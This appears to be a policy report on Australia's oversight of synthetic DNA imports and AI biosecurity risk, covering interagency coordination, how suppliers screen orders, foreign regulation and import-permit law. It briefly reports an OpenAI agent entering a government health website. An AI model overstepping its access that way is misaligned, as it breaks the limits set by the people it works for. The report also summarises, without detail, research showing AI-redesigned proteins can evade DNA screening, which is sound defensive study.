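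At the workshop, officials agreed on an approach they called "Protect and Promote". They wanted rules that dealt with the risk without over-regulating, partly because biotechnology earns Australia significant revenue. In that context, they judged that current regulations gave "a certain level of protection for now". The OGTR described proposed changes to the legal definitions of gene technology and genetically modified organisms. DISR suggested a single guide to the rules for start-ups, which may not know what the law requires. Foreign Affairs, CSIRO and the Defence science group stressed international cooperation. According to the record, a gap is likely between international and domestic standards.

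The later meeting dealt more directly with DNA orders. DAFF said that most "traditional" DNA synthesis companies had a strong record of voluntarily screening orders for sensitive sequences, but that falling costs had brought new firms into the industry. Home Affairs reported that the US administration was encouraging like-minded countries to consider screening frameworks, with different degrees of compulsion. DAFF said the United States and the European Union had put education ahead of more burdensome rules. Members also asked whether keeping a gene catalogue in Australia could reduce the risk from rising imports of genetic material.

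DAFF, the department in charge of import permits, knew by January 2026 at the latest that the market for synthetic DNA was changing, and it told other agencies. Voluntary screening works best when a few established companies make most of the DNA and care about their reputations. New firms competing on price may have less reason to screen, although the released text does not show whether DAFF thought they were less careful.

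The department redacted the rest of the sentence about new entrants after the word "industry". In the workshop record, it also removed the end of a sentence that begins "While attendees noted industry compliance with regulations is good". The word "while" suggests that a reservation followed. Some numbered paragraphs are missing, including two just before the workshop's conclusion about current protection.

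According to notes on the pages, the department made these deletions mainly under exemptions for information that could damage national security or international relations. It also used an exemption for methods of preventing or detecting breaches of the law and another for material from intelligence agencies, so the hidden text probably draws on intelligence as well as policy advice. Officials may have been more worried than the released passages suggest. Or they may have had evidence that the risk was low and preferred not to reveal how they knew.

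The name SYNAPSE does not appear in the searchable text of the release, but most of the 21 pages are not searchable, so it is unclear from the documents whether officials use the name.

### What is known about SYNAPSE

Nearly all public information about SYNAPSE under that name comes from Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors. In the charity's May 2026 release on EIN Presswire, he said DAFF had been co-chairing the group with Home Affairs "for over a year", which would mean it started by about May 2025. He said the participants included the Federal Police, CSIRO, Defence "and others", and that the National AI Plan refers to the group.

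The plan supports part of this account. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits Home Affairs there with "coordinating a multiagency group on synthetic biology and AI". The Australian Government (2026) used almost the same words in its March response to the Senate committee on AI, so the group was still active then. Neither document uses the name SYNAPSE, mentions DAFF as co-chair, lists members or gives a start date.

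Sadler is probably describing the same group, since Home Affairs is unlikely to run two on such a narrow subject. His charity was also in regular contact with ministers' offices and may have learned the details from them. In its emails from November 2025, though, the charity said only that Home Affairs had "convened a whole of government working group". Sadler is the only source so far for the co-chair arrangement.

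If DAFF co-chairs the group, the department that can change import permits will have helped run the discussion for more than a year, and would find it hard to claim that AI is another department's responsibility. If Home Affairs chairs the group alone, DAFF may be there mainly to answer questions.

The Home Affairs meeting record could be from SYNAPSE, since it refers to "members", covers both synthetic biology and AI, and includes remarks by DAFF, Home Affairs and DISR. It could equally be from another committee. If it is from SYNAPSE, the group was comparing foreign approaches and sharing information at the start of 2026, which is useful but still some way from making a decision.

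Neither the plan nor the government's response mentions any powers or outputs for SYNAPSE. An interagency group of this kind normally has no legal powers, and each member keeps whatever powers its Act provides. Even if SYNAPSE agreed that imported DNA needed screening, the Director of Biosecurity would still have to make screening a condition of import. The group may have written advice for ministers that nobody outside government has seen.

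On 20 November 2025, twelve days before the plan's release, the advocacy organisation Good Ancestors suggested wording for it that would have announced mandatory screening of all imported synthetic DNA. The assistant minister's office replied that it had raised synthetic DNA with the department. The plan mentioned the group but not the screening requirement. In February 2026 Good Ancestors told the office it was pleased that the plan mentioned the group and wanted to see "concrete action", according to emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released.

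### Following one order through the system

Suppose a person in Australia who intends to hurt people downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. The model helps them plan a project. They have an import permit, and they order DNA from an overseas supplier that does not screen.

It is not clear that any Australian body could have stopped the model from giving the advice. The Australian AI Safety Institute might have tested the model beforehand. DISR told the Home Affairs meeting that the international network of AI safety institutes tests leading open models, and that the Institute would take this into account in planning its work. But testing a model does not remove it from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Muhammad Amir argues in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that privacy, consumer and workplace laws cannot reach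 an open model running offline.

The regulator that the government proposed in November 2026 might partly change this. According to Piper Alderman, it would enforce duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. But a foreign developer that only posts a model online may not count as operating in Australia, and the model may not be advanced enough to count as frontier AI. Even if the developer were covered, the regulator could act against it but could not easily recover copies people had already downloaded.

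The next opportunity to intervene is when the order is placed. The supplier is a foreign company and has not broken Australian law by failing to screen the order. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade could press the supplier's government to require screening. It has some experience with this kind of diplomacy through its work on common export controls in the Australia Group, an informal association of governments that tries to stop the spread of materials for chemical and biological weapons. Diplomacy might improve the situation in a few years, but it would not stop this order.

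DAFF is the first body with clear authority over the transaction. It could have made the permit conditional on using a supplier that screens, or looked more closely at the applicant. Without such a condition, an officer who inspects the parcel sees an ordinary import with a valid permit. Border Force can detain prohibited goods, but it would need a reason to suspect these.

In the laboratory, which agency is responsible depends on what the person does with the DNA. If they make a genetically modified organism, they may need authorisation under the Gene Technology Act, and working without it can be an offence. If they obtain or produce a listed dangerous agent, the health portfolio's scheme also applies. Both schemes rely heavily on people to register, apply and keep records. A person planning an attack might do none of this, or might work in an approved laboratory where the project looks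 routine.

The Federal Police have the broadest power to deal with the person directly, because the Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act makes it a crime to develop or acquire biological agents for anything other than peaceful purposes. They can act before an attack, but only if they find out about the plan. In this case there was no model log that a company could hand over, the supplier did not check the order, and the permit was valid, so the best source of information would probably be a suspicious colleague. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reports that Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the Federal Police, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that agencies would need stronger capabilities to identify and respond to malicious activity related to AI, though he was not speaking specifically about biology.

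If all of this failed and people became ill, state hospitals would see the first patients and the Australian Centre for Disease Control would help work out what was happening.

So DAFF, the gene technology and health regulators, and the police could each have acted, but no single clue would have given any of them reason to. The Institute might have known that the model gave dangerous advice. DAFF had the permit application, and the OGTR may have had a record of the laboratory. An experienced investigator with all three pieces of information might have asked questions, although thousands of innocent researchers could fit the same description. SYNAPSE is a natural place to agree on how agencies should share such information, but nothing the government has published suggests that SYNAPSE handles individual cases.

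### Whether coordination is enough

The government has left powers where they are and had the agencies talk to each other. This has clear advantages for imports, because one official, the Director of Biosecurity, can already set permit conditions, so the government would gain little by reorganising departments first. A lead minister from outside agriculture would still have to persuade the Director, and might spend months setting up an office before trying. Good Ancestors' own stress test found that existing regulators could improve their rules, which is a reason to have them do it.

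Coordination also keeps biologists involved. If Home Affairs took over, it might treat ordinary researchers as security risks, which might make them less willing to talk to the government. Officials at the Home Affairs meeting thought companies might avoid contact if they expected it to lead to regulation.

A committee can discuss a problem for a long time without any member being at fault. According to Sadler, by May 2026 SYNAPSE had existed for more than a year and DAFF had told colleagues about new firms in the market, but the permit system still did not require screening. Outsiders cannot tell whether DAFF had rejected the idea for good reasons or was waiting for another agency's advice. Parliament can ask the agriculture minister why a permit lacks a condition, but it is less clear which minister should explain what SYNAPSE has achieved.

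Anthony Albanese has made a similar criticism. When he announced the Office of AI in July 2026, he said AI "touches on the work of every minister and department" and that the government had been responding "issue by issue, sector by sector" (The Daily Aus, *Prime Minister says he is setting up an “Office of AI”*). *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the Office's purpose as replacing that approach with a single national framework. This purpose is hard to reconcile with the National AI Plan's rule, which is deliberately sector-by-sector.

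Biosecurity lacks a lead agency for AI, and the Office of AI does not yet fill that role. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's official page lists the Office's work on the AI standards, data centres and copyright, but does not mention biology. Mansour and colleagues, lawyers at Clayton Utz, noted in July that the government had not defined whether the Office would coordinate, set standards or enforce them. In November, the prime minister, his deputy and the ministers for home affairs and industry partly resolved this by proposing a separate regulator for enforcement. The agriculture and health ministers did not take part in the announcement. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the regulator would form part of the AI bills the government was writing.

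Some evidence suggests that a central lead can get results. After an OpenAI agent entered a government health website, the prime minister's department led a review across several agencies. The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations and published them in November 2026, within about two months of the incident becoming public. That is a much clearer result than anything SYNAPSE has published. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ministers had an embarrassing incident to explain and most work on biological threats takes place in private. A central office may also lose interest once a story leaves the news.

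Each agency that could take the lead has a weakness. DAFF controls import permits, but these don't cover DNA made in Australia, and its main expertise is in pests and diseases. Home Affairs understands deliberate threats but cannot set permit conditions or license laboratories. The Office of AI has the prime minister's authority but no published role in biosecurity. Health may be a better candidate than its low profile suggests, because its portfolio covers modified organisms, listed agents and outbreaks, but it has no particular authority over AI companies.

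Another option, drawn from other countries, is to write a national strategy before deciding who should lead it. The 2025 article *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, in The Strategist, argued that Australia was behind other countries on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and cited Britain's updated Biological Security Strategy of 2023 as one example. A strategy would at least make the division of work public, though it would not give any agency new powers.

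For imported DNA, a lead agency would add little except pressure, because the Director of Biosecurity can already act. Coordination would help less with DNA made in Australia, benchtop synthesisers and open-weight models, because the agencies involved have few direct powers over them. The open letter asked DAFF to review domestic production and benchtop machines along with its import rules, in consultation with other agencies. If DAFF agreed, it would temporarily lead on equipment that may never cross the border as biological material.

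A more modest change would require one minister to report publicly on the whole path, while each regulator keeps its existing powers. That minister could not order the Director of Biosecurity to impose a permit condition. But when it was unclear which of two agencies was responsible for a problem, Parliament would know whom to ask, and the minister would have to say which one was dealing with it.

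## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Whether a screening rule for imported DNA would protect Australians depends on how well overseas suppliers screen and how many of them do it.

### From order to dispatch

A customer sends the supplier a sequence as a text file of letters, and the supplier's software compares it with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds nothing of concern, the order can go ahead. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Gammack, chief executive of the American supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, describes this process.

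An order that produces a match may still be legitimate. A university team working on a vaccine may need a gene from a dangerous virus, and the supplier can look up the team's publications and employer. The supplier should refuse a customer who has no institution and no convincing explanation, and may report the order to the police.

Suppliers can also keep records of what they made and for whom. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), an appeal by American scientists and executives, calls for these records so that investigators can trace a threat to its source, even if no single sequence looked worrying at the time.

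A match is hard to define. Under a framework that the US government issued in 2024 and has since replaced, suppliers compared each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with known sequences, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A stretch was a sequence of concern if its closest match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a US control list. The framework exempted stretches that also occur, letter for letter, in an unregulated organism. Related organisms share a lot of DNA, so without this exemption suppliers would have flagged many orders for harmless genes.

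False alarms are still common. Many screening tools identify sequences with 95% accuracy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. If a tool wrongly flagged 5% of harmless orders and only one order in 100,000 were dangerous, staff would have to review about 5,000 false alarms for each dangerous order. The numbers in this example are invented, but any tool that looks for something very rare has this problem. Stewart notes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the human reviews are expensive. A supplier could save money by making its software less sensitive, but it would miss more dangerous orders.

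Software also misses things that are not on its list. In 2017 researchers used legally purchased DNA to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people. The suppliers' checks raised no alarm because horsepox was not a listed agent, although smallpox sequences would have triggered one. A new sequence that resembles nothing in the database is even harder to catch. Each supplier also sees only its own orders, so it does not know what a customer has bought elsewhere.

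Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist, but checking customers costs more. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer. AI assistance cut this to $1.18, and the checks were at least as accurate. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210, so a manual check would equal 7% to 20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%.

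Suppliers pay for screening, though they can pass some of the cost on to customers, and they lose the sales they refuse. The public gets most of the benefit. Gammack wants the government to regulate his own industry because, he says, suppliers who skip screening may win the orders that careful ones delay or turn down. Established suppliers might also gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the policy's challenges.

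### Where the 80% figure comes from

American screening began as a private initiative. Companies started working on safeguards after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and they had screening software by the middle of the decade (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members, which include start-ups and multinationals in the United States, Europe, Britain and China, agree to screen both orders and customers.

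The IGSC estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of global commercial capacity for gene synthesis, according to the Arms Control Association. The figure is often quoted as their share of the market, but it measures how much DNA they could make, not their share of orders or of companies. It is also nine years old and comes from an interested party. New firms have entered the market since 2017, as DAFF told other agencies at the meeting recorded in the Home Affairs documents.

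Companies outside the consortium may screen carefully, so the Association's conclusion that the remaining fifth of production goes unscreened does not follow. Some members may also screen badly.

IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. This target is easily confused with the other 80% figure, but it refers to the number of companies. IFP counts roughly 200 gene synthesis suppliers worldwide, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. A few large IGSC members could hold most of the capacity even if most companies were not members. For Australia, the useful number would be the share of imported orders that suppliers have screened, which cannot be calculated from the 2017 estimate.

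### What tests of screening have found

The most direct way to test screening is to place an order and see whether the supplier asks questions. IFP cites a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Experts disagreed about the study's methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies support the general finding, including one that IFP's writers worked on. They also had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them anything.

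A fragment is not a complete virus. The studies are also unpublished, so outsiders can't check them. There is good reason to keep them private, because an attacker could use the details to choose suppliers, but it means readers have to trust authors who work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects.

In a better-documented test of the screening software, reported in Science in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that some of the new sequences escaped detection. The researchers worked with suppliers on fixes, which screening companies released before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Stewart reports that the updated software could catch most but not all sequences disguised by the AI tools of the time.

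The team ran the test on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. IFP adds that when researchers redesigned a few harmless proteins in a similar way and made them in a laboratory, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. An attacker would need a sequence that evades the screening software and still works, which is harder than evading it alone. IFP therefore treats AI-assisted evasion as less urgent than suppliers that don't screen at all.

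In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that because of AI agents, many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further repairs. They also warned that progress in assembling DNA means checks on gene-length orders are no longer enough on their own. They run Sentinel Bio's work on screening, yet they accept that screening might one day become less robust than they had hoped. Because a tool that passes this year may fail next year, a government that requires screening would have to keep paying for updates and new tests.

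### Four ways to require it

Governments can recommend screening or require it through grants, imports or a general law.

| Approach | Who has to act | Consequence of ignoring it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Suppliers that choose to | Possible damage to reputation | Suppliers that save money by not screening |
| Condition of research funding | Publicly funded researchers, and suppliers that want their business | Loss of funding | Privately funded buyers |
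| Condition of import | Importers, and through them foreign suppliers | Refusal or loss of a permit | DNA made inside the country |
| General statutory duty | Every supplier the law covers | Penalties set by law | Foreign suppliers, unless the law also covers sales from abroad |

The United States has the most experience with the first two. The US health department's guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers verify anyone who will receive a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer. The 2024 framework required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screened orders, but suppliers only had to declare that they did so. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

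From 13 October 2026, the old framework was due to require suppliers to screen for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

The White House finally issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main terms. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

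- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run mock attacks on suppliers and their tools. This is the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, under which suppliers assessed their own screening. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

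The US policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both covered and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to start. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers some of the wording too vague and objects that the policy leaves out sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026), an account of a Science report. A later president could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

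Congress could close these gaps with a general duty, which signatories of an open letter requested in June 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organised the letter with IFP. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA suppliers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They asked Congress to act "this session", while acknowledging that the evidence on the present threat from AI was mixed.

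By mid-November Congress had not done so. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were still pending, and NTI hoped that a merged version would pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The Senate bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would apply to every supplier selling to American customers and provide for audits and mock attacks, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains. The November policy came five months after the letter, but it carried out the May 2025 order, so it is not clear that the letter made much difference.

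IFP mentions plans for screening in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, but says no government had put a mandate into effect by June 2026. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and its government has named mandatory screening a priority. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would mostly loosen regulation but includes screening as a security measure. New Zealand's government has introduced legislation with screening requirements. Australia is therefore not the only comparable country without a general screening law. The United States is ahead on verification and funding conditions, and an Australian government could attach similar conditions to its own research grants.

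American rules may help Australia even if Australia does nothing. Hopkins argues that access to the US market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. An Australian laboratory that uses the same supplier would benefit too. However, American rules do little to stop a buyer who looks for a supplier with no American customers. A condition on Australian import permits would target those orders.

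### The British cost-benefit estimate

The best-known economic case for mandatory screening comes from Britain. IFP cites cost-benefit analyses by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research organisation. They weigh the costs to industry, government and researchers against the economic losses, deaths and illness that screening would avert by preventing pandemics. The estimated benefit for Britain is £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years.

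If the two figures describe the same annual costs and benefits, they imply that screening would cost about £60 million and prevent about £210 million in damage each year. The policy would still break even if the benefits were roughly 70% smaller than estimated.

That margin is comfortable only if the estimate of pandemic risk is roughly right. IFP says there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so analysts can't calculate a rate from past attacks. They have to judge how likely an attack is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood. Either judgement could easily be more than 70% too high or too low.

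Several assumptions may not hold for Australia. Its population is less than half of Britain's, so the same pandemic would probably do less total damage, although its smaller research sector would also cost less to regulate. An Australian import rule would not stop a pandemic that began with DNA delivered elsewhere. Australia could get some of the benefit free if other countries make their suppliers screen orders.

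The costs might also be lower. Foreign suppliers that already screen for American customers would mainly need to prove it to Australian importers. But a supplier with few Australian customers might decide the paperwork was not worthwhile and stop selling to them, leaving researchers with fewer choices and perhaps higher prices.

The benefits estimated for Britain also come from preventing pandemics. In Australia, an attack on crops or livestock could close export markets without making anyone ill. A proper Australian estimate would include that risk, and would count only the benefits of screening that suppliers would not do anyway.

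### Other suppliers, research and benchtop machines

Critics of screening rules say that a dangerous buyer will go to a supplier that doesn't screen. IFP replies that screening can also deter people from trying and help the police catch them. It worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande to build a model that assigns a probability to each step an attacker might take. The attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. Someone may also report the attempt to the police.

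In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% has almost no benefit. The benefit grows quickly above 50% to 60% and becomes substantial at 70% to 80%. Part of the reason is that, if screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier has a 72% chance of being caught when 80% of suppliers screen, but only an 18% chance when 20% do. In either case, an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid screening by ordering from one of them.

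So the reply depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, and IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. This is hard to reconcile with rules that require researchers to buy only from certified suppliers, because researchers need a way to find out which suppliers are certified. The November policy has this problem, and an Australian permit condition might too. A general duty to screen in the main producing countries would reduce the problem, since an attacker would have to assume that every supplier there screens. China matters most because it has the most suppliers.

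A second complaint is that screening burdens research. The cost per customer looks modest, especially with AI assistance, but researchers may care more about delays. A false alarm that holds up an order for a week can delay an experiment for longer. IFP suggests a shared credential, so that a researcher could prove their identity and purpose once and order from any supplier. That would help regular customers most. Someone at a new company, or without a long list of publications, might still have to wait while the supplier decided.

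Esvelt expects the American policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers, and the threat to a whole institution's funding may make administrators more cautious than the government intended. An Australian rule could avoid some of this by putting the burden of proof on suppliers instead of having each laboratory investigate them.

Benchtop synthesisers are harder to deal with because their users can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The Arms Control Association wrote in 2025 that recent models could make strands of up to 120 bases, far shorter than most genes, though it expected this limit to rise. Export controls agreed through the Australia Group cover machines that can produce strands of more than 1,500 bases, so they do not apply to a machine limited to 120 bases.

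The American policy addresses part of the objection by requiring new machines to block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under strict conditions. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. Building in the checks before the machines were sold would have been easier, and Australia still has that option for machines its laboratories have yet to buy. According to Monrad and colleagues, nobody in the world seems to work full-time on securing these machines.

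Gronvall's broader reservation is that people can modify existing organisms without ordering a whole genome. IFP likewise says governments need to control live pathogens as well as synthetic DNA, because someone who already has a pathogen does not have to build one. Gronvall supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural outbreak.

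## Requiring screening through import permits

Importers already need a permit for some of the synthetic DNA they bring into Australia. The open letter of 4 May 2026 asked the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, to add a condition to those permits requiring holders to use only suppliers that screen. The effect would depend on which DNA needs a permit and on who would check that suppliers screen.

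### How synthetic DNA enters the country

Under section 174 of the Biosecurity Act, two officials can jointly set conditions that anyone importing a class of goods must meet (Australian Government, 2026, text for 1 January 2026). They are the Director of Biosecurity, who heads DAFF, and the Director of Human Biosecurity, who acts for the health department. One condition they can set is that the importer must hold a permit. The main set of rules under that section, the *Biosecurity (Conditionally Nonprohibited Goods) Determination 2021* (Australian Government, 2022), covers DNA.

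The Act gives the Director the power to impose import conditions. DAFF publishes the conditions in BICON, where importers look up those that apply to their goods. The letter's signatories wrote that BICON gives the Director this power, which is not strictly correct.

According to DAFF's *Importing nucleic acid*, last updated in May 2023, importers need a permit for synthetic DNA that matches a sequence from a microorganism or infectious agent, such as a virus. DAFF considers that a synthetic copy "presents the same biosecurity risk" as DNA taken from the organism. It doesn't require a permit for "synthetic genetic material homologous to sequences from multicellular organisms", unless the sequence matches a prion or a parasite. A synthetic mouse gene, for example, usually doesn't need a permit, though other import conditions still apply.

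Many laboratories use a standard permit, which has conditions the holder can't negotiate. Applicants judge for themselves whether they can meet the conditions, and the application costs $209, according to DAFF's *Standard permits for biological products*. Anyone who can't meet the conditions must apply for a non-standard permit, for which DAFF assesses the risk in more detail.

DAFF's *Permit to import conditionally non-prohibited goods* (2022) set specific conditions for the Walter and Eliza Hall Institute, a medical research institute in Melbourne. The institute could import DNA matching a disease agent unless the agent was a plant pathogen, caused a listed human disease or was on DAFF's list of animal pathogens of concern. The DNA had to be highly purified and unable to replicate. The institute needed further written approval before using it to make any microorganism that could replicate.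 The permit expired in November 2024, and DAFF may have changed the wording since.

The letter does not mention that this standard permit already excluded, on paper, many of the most dangerous sequences. But the institute could use a product label, an invoice or a supplier's declaration to prove that a consignment complied. The permit covered "various exporters" in "various countries". It restricted what the institute could buy but did not require the supplier to check the sequence or the customer.

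The Director of Biosecurity decides on permits, usually through a delegate. A biosecurity worker must first assess the risk of the goods. The Director must then consider that assessment and whether the permit needs conditions to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Director can request more information from the applicant or anyone else who may have relevant knowledge. If the Director misses the deadline, the application legally counts as refused. Applicants can seek a review of a refusal or a condition.

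A permit holder who breaks a condition faces up to five years in prison, a fine of 1,000 penalty units or both. (A penalty unit is a standard amount for calculating Commonwealth fines.) A lesser offence carries a fine of up to 60 units, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder meant to break the condition or was careless. The goods may also be destroyed or sent back overseas at the holder's expense.

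DAFF can also check the parcel. Most international mail leaves biosecurity control when it leaves the mail centre, but the Biosecurity Regulation (Australian Government, 2026) makes an exception for goods that importers may use only for laboratory or research purposes. Those goods stay under control until DAFF, or someone acting with its approval, releases them. Whoever releases DNA that arrives under a standard laboratory permit will therefore probably at least look at its paperwork.

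### What the open letter asked for

The letter, which DISR (2026) released with its covering email, made three requests.

First, every permit for synthetic DNA should require the holder to buy from a supplier that screens orders for sequences of concern. If the supplier finds one, it should verify who the customer is and whether the order is legitimate. The government would need a way to check that suppliers comply.

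The signatories also wanted DAFF to prioritise using the "fit and proper person" test on applicants for higher-risk DNA, and to publish clear criteria for its use.

Finally, they asked DAFF to review whether the rules as a whole were adequate. The review would look at DNA made in Australia, controls on benchtop synthesisers and ways to verify suppliers' compliance. DAFF would consult other agencies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute, as well as industry, academics and civil society.

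The signatories wanted the government to publicise these steps. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors explained in the press release on EIN Presswire that screening deters people only if they know about it.

The letter had "over 125" signatories according to its covering email and "over 120" according to the press release of the same day. They included Kate Chaney, a federal member of parliament; Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote a book on existential risk; and an Anthropic employee who works on safety and security. Cassidy Nelson also signed. She directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank whose British cost-benefit analysis the letter cites. A few signatories work in genomics and may well order DNA themselves, but the list also has teachers, students, a pharmacist and a therapist, so the total is a better measure of public support than of expert agreement.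 No signatory lists an affiliation with a DNA supplier, although the main request concerns what suppliers do.

### Whether the law already allows it

The signatories told Collins that the Director could impose the condition "immediately, without new legislation". For DNA that needs a permit, I think they are right that no new legislation is needed. The Director can put conditions on new and existing permits. A condition can require the holder to do something before the goods arrive, which would cover choosing a supplier.

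DAFF has already used its powers in similar ways. Most standard permits let the holder buy from any manufacturer, but DAFF notes that some name a specific one. In August 2022, DAFF extended its standard permit for disease-agent DNA, which had covered only DNA taken directly from the agent, to synthetic copies. That change made importing easier, but it shows that DAFF can rewrite the conditions for synthetic DNA without going to Parliament.

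One problem with "immediately" is that the letter went to the minister. According to notes in the Australian Government's text of the Act, the minister cannot direct the Director on permit decisions. Collins could encourage the Director to add the condition and say publicly that she wanted it, but she could not order it.

She can order a formal study called a Biosecurity Import Risk Analysis, which assesses a type of goods and can recommend conditions. Under the Australian Government's regulation, the Director has up to 30 months to finish one, not counting some pauses, and the public must have at least 60 days to comment on a draft. This would be a slow way to get a condition that the Director can already impose.

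The bigger gap is DNA that doesn't need a permit. The condition requested in the letter would apply to "all BICON import permits for synthetic nucleic acids", so it could not bind an importer who has no permit. DAFF's exemption depends on which organism a sequence resembles, while suppliers screen for sequences of concern, including those for toxins. The exemption therefore doesn't exactly match what suppliers screen for. The exemption also relies on the importer describing the DNA correctly.

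The two Directors could close this gap by amending the 2021 Determination to require screening for all imported synthetic DNA, with or without a permit. They would need a new risk assessment first. The amendment would be a legislative instrument, which is a binding rule that officials make under an existing Act. Parliament can normally veto such rules, but not this type. The signatories' claim therefore still holds if "without new legislation" means without a new Act. However, the health department's Director would have to agree to the amendment.

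Another advantage of this route is that a determination can refer to an outside document and automatically follow later versions, provided the document is publicly available. The Directors could therefore adopt an international screening standard without having to amend the rules each time the standard changed. This could save a lot of work, since AI tools can make screening software out of date.

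If the Director thought the danger was urgent, they could also suspend imports of a class of goods for up to six months, with extensions, but they would have to find that the risk was unacceptable. Suspending imports of all synthetic DNA would stop a great deal of ordinary research. A suspension that covered only unscreened DNA would need most of the same paperwork as a permit condition, so it would not save much time.

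### What the Director would have to find

The legal standard for import decisions is Australia's "appropriate level of protection". The Act defines this as a high level of protection "aimed at reducing biosecurity risks to a very low level, but not to zero". The biosecurity worker must apply this standard when assessing the goods' risk, and the Director must be satisfied that the worker did so.

The signatories claim that officers have "reasonable grounds" to treat unscreened DNA as an unacceptable risk. This is closer to the test for keeping a particular consignment in isolation than to the test for adding a permit condition. To add one, the Director would rely on a risk assessment and have to judge whether the condition was needed.

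Assessors could disagree about what counts as "very low", because biosecurity risk combines likelihood with potential harm. One who thinks an attack with imported DNA is extremely unlikely might conclude that the risk is already very low. Another might agree about the likelihood but give more weight to the possibility of a pandemic. The evidence on AI uplift doesn't resolve this disagreement.

I think the Act also covers deliberate misuse, at least for pathogens, though this is less obvious. Its definition of biosecurity risk does not mention intent, and a virus that someone releases on purpose can spread in Australia just as an accidentally released one can. DAFF also accepts that the danger may lie in what someone makes from the DNA after it arrives. One of the two risks it gives for importing synthetic DNA is the "ability to synthesise viable infectious agents".

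An importer who challenged the condition would have a better argument. The Director has to consider the risk associated with the goods, and the importer could argue that a supplier's screening doesn't affect that risk, because a given piece of DNA is chemically the same whether or not the supplier screened the order.

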